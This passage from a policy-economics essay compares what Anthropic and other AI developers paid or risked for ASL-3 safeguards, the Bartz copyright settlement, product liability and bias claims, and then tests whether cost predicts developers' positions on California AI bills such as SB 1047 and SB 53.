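| ASL-3 safeguards, seen from September 2023 | $0.5 million | $14 million | $57 million | As above |
| ASL-3 safeguards, first full year | $50 million | $256 million | $786 million | As above |
| Pirated books, seen from September 2023 | $17 million | $300 million | $7.3 billion | Chance of a suit 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9; chance that it succeeds or settles 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7; $750, $3,109 or $30,000 per work |
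| Pirated books, as settled | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | None: the agreed sum |
| Wrongful-death claims against OpenAI | $1.3 million | $32 million | $896 million | 8, 8 or 80 claims; chance of paying 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7; $1 million, $10 million or $20 million each |
| Bias claim that reaches a model developer | $0.1 million | $2 million | $216 million | Chance of a claim 0.01, 0.05 or 0.3; chance that it succeeds 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5; $180 million, $180 million or $1.8 billion |

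The estimates that depend on a lawsuit include a factor of 0.8 for a two-year delay and leave out legal fees. The copyright estimate for 2023 uses the number of works in the final settlement, which Anthropic could not have known then.

As of September 2023, the estimated burden from the books was about 21 times that from the safeguards. The ranges overlap, so a reader who thought a copyright suit unlikely could rank the safeguards higher. The estimate for product liability is about twice the 2023 estimate for the safeguards, and the estimate for bias is below it. Once the safeguards were running, they cost more in a single year than the middle estimates for product liability and bias combined.

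Comparing each sum with the company's revenue better shows how large a burden it was. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic's own headline figure was $81 billion on 31 October. The company calculates that figure by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one strong month can inflate it. The table uses the $67.8 billion figure for Anthropic and an annualized $50 billion from late November for OpenAI.

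| Sum | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | 33% |
| Bartz settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's annualized revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| ASL-3 safeguards, $256 million | Anthropic's revenue in the same twelve months | 1.3% |
| Wrongful-death claims, $32 million | OpenAI's annualized revenue | 0.06% |
| Bias claim, $2 million | OpenAI's annualized revenue | 0.004% |

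The settlement was a serious expense when Anthropic agreed to it, in a year when the company lost more than $8 billion on its operations. By late 2026 it equaled eight days of revenue. It was still larger than the $974 million operating profit Anthropic made in the second quarter of 2026, and the company returned to an operating loss in the third. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so neither the settlement nor the safeguards threatened its survival.

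### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

| Change to the middle estimate | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count six years of safeguards, not one | Safeguards overtake the Bartz settlement |
| Attribute less than an eighth of the safeguard spending to the promise | Safeguards fall below product liability |
| Give OpenAI more than 64 wrongful-death claims, not eight | Product liability overtakes a year of safeguards |
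| Make it certain that a developer owes $180 million for bias | Bias overtakes product liability, but not a year of safeguards |
| Add a 10% chance of owing $15.5 billion for training on books | Copyright stays ahead of almost 12 years of safeguards |

The number of years matters because a settlement is eventually paid off, but filters add costs for as long as the models run. At the third-quarter rate, 1.3% of Anthropic's revenue is about $880 million a year, so the total would exceed the settlement in less than two years. The newer filters make this less likely. If they add 1% to inference costs, and those costs equal 30% of revenue, running them on every model would cost about $200 million a year.

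The weakest point in the estimate is how much of the spending on filters to attribute to the policy. Amodei writes that the filters reduce Anthropic's margins but that using them is "the right thing to do", and he adds that nothing requires other companies to keep theirs. If Anthropic would have built the filters without a policy, the promise itself cost very little. The policy does seem to have prompted their development, so some of the spending should count as its cost, but nobody outside the company can say whether that share is 30% or 90%.

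A company can't lose more than it has, so once copyright damages would bankrupt it, a larger figure adds nothing to its expected cost. According to Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025), Anthropic could have faced up to $1 trillion in damages at trial. A 1% chance of that would have an expected cost of $10 billion only if the company had $1 trillion to lose.

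The ranking changes most if the framework promise is a pause. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. A pause that kept revenue flat for that quarter would have cost 3.6 times as much as the Bartz settlement. That figure is close to an upper limit, because existing models would have kept attracting customers. But losing just 28% of the growth would have matched the settlement.

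A pause has also become harder to afford. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic must pay for most of the computing power it has ordered, whether or not it uses it. By November its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $9 billion a month. During a pause in training the company could use much of this capacity to serve customers, but probably not all of it. Anthropic's original policy therefore contained one promise that cost less than its copyright obligation, which the company kept, and another that could have cost several times more, which it dropped.

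### Keeping a duty and breaking it

A serious objection to the tables above is that a fair comparison should use costs of the same kind, and these two differ. Anthropic spent the $256 million keeping a voluntary promise, but it agreed to the $1.5 billion, a court-enforced payment, because it was accused of breaking a duty.

Anthropic could have kept the copyright duty cheaply by buying the books. Deven Desai, a law professor, gave Bloomberg Government an average price of about $20 per book. At that price, even all seven million books that the authors accused Anthropic of downloading would have cost about $140 million. A developer that kept both duties would therefore have paid more for its safety promise than for its books.

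The order reverses for a developer that breaks both. Anthropic's copying cost it $1.5 billion. Skipping the filters would have hurt its reputation somewhat and perhaps led some staff to leave. It would probably have faced no fine before 2026 and at most a small one since.

This makes the critics' charge more precise. The ASL-3 promise took some expense to keep, but the penalty for breaking it was very small. A court's power to enforce a payment also affects when a company pays. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic made a $450 million settlement payment on 19 August 2026, five weeks before the deadline.

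### Who controls each duty

Some of the difference between the duties doesn't appear in any estimate of money.

| Feature | Framework promise | Copyright | Product liability | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the trigger | The developer, by declaring a threshold reached | The owner, who can sue once someone copies the work | The injured person or family | Applicants and agencies, though New York City employers decide whether their tools count |
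| Who judges compliance | The developer's executives | Courts | Judges and juries | Courts and agencies |
| Who can rewrite the duty | The developer's board | Congress, and courts through fair use | Legislatures and courts | Legislatures, courts and, in part, agencies |
| Does it cover past conduct? | Mostly not; it concerns future models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Control over a promise is worth most to a company when the promise is expensive. The formula represents control over the trigger as the chance that the company declares a crossing, and control over the text as the chance that the promise survives. For the ASL-3 safeguards, setting both chances to 1 would have raised the expected cost in 2023 only from $14 million to about $19 million, because the company was likely to keep an affordable promise anyway. For a pause with a 0.2 chance of survival, taking away the company's right to rewrite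 the text would have multiplied the expected cost by five.

Liability for past conduct is harder to escape. Developers can lobby for a milder copyright law, but a new law would not normally cancel existing claims.

### What developers supported and opposed

If developers embrace duties about catastrophic risk because those duties are cheap, they should resist the expensive ones and accept cheap measures against present harms. If they embrace them because they think catastrophes matter more, they should accept the expensive duties too. California's legislature has considered both cheap and expensive bills on catastrophic risk and on present harms, so both explanations can be tested there.

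SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the costly bill on catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, include a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A first violation that caused harm could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained on $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, which is 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

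OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its author that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to enforce standards before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted some of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

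A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a much less demanding bill, noting that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Meta both spoke favourably of the bill after he signed it.

Present-harm bills show a similar pattern.

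| | Low cost to developers | High cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53: Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta welcomed it once signed | SB 1047: OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support; Musk backed it |
| Present harm | AB 3211, labels on AI-generated content: OpenAI supported it | AB 1064, strict limits on companion chatbots for children: technology trade groups opposed it |

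OpenAI supported AB 3211 in the same month that it opposed SB 1047. It already labeled the images its models made with information about their origin, so AB 3211 would have required little new work. In October 2025, OpenAI welcomed California's law on companion chatbots, a month after introducing its own parental controls. Newsom signed that law and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. In copyright, where the potential cost is largest, OpenAI and Google urged the US government in March 2025 to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted work.

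In these cases, cost predicts the companies' positions better than the type of harm does, but there are only a few cases, and the bills differed in other ways. A company could sincerely think that SB 1047 was badly written and SB 53 was better. OpenAI's preference for federal rules also predates both bills, since Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to license the most capable models. But supporting a licence that nobody has drafted is easier than supporting a bill that is about to pass, so his request is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to bear the cost of regulation.

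Two cases fit the cost explanation poorly. Anthropic gave qualified support to a bill that could have become expensive, and Musk supported it more strongly. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires only a summary of a model's training data. The company argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, so it may have considered the requirement expensive even though it appears cheap.

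Amodei's position is harder to classify. He prefers to start with transparency rules and add stricter laws once the risks are clearer, and he thinks a targeted law on biological weapons may soon be warranted. Such a law would not cost Anthropic much if it required filters the company already runs, and it would stop rivals from saving money by removing theirs. His argument that voluntary action can't solve this problem is sound, and it also suits Anthropic commercially.

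### The problem of bias, and of motive

Most safety frameworks leave out bias, and this omission is the hardest to explain if developers chose catastrophic risk because it was cheap. By the estimates above, a bias claim costs a model developer less than any other duty, mainly because the law places most of the burden on employers, landlords and software vendors. A developer looking only for an inexpensive promise could have made one about bias. Seven companies did in July 2023, when they promised the White House they would prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination.

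One possible reason is that outsiders can check a promise about bias immediately. Researchers can test a model on job applications the day it comes out, and a lawyer can quote the promise in a discrimination case. If that deterred developers, the important difference was how soon someone could hold them to the promise, not its direct cost. The simpler explanation is that developers wrote the frameworks to prevent catastrophes and left bias to other teams.

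The low cost of a promise doesn't show which motive produced it. People often mean the promises that are easy to make, and a company that worried about biological weapons in 2023 would have had good reason to promise safeguards for later models even if making the promise cost it nothing. Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to spend money on such worries, but doesn't set an amount. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

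Public statements are poor evidence of motive because companies write them for different audiences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose such dangers whatever it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the same filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic was reassuring investors who might dislike expensive safety promises, although its safety policy had earlier reassured readers who wanted such promises.
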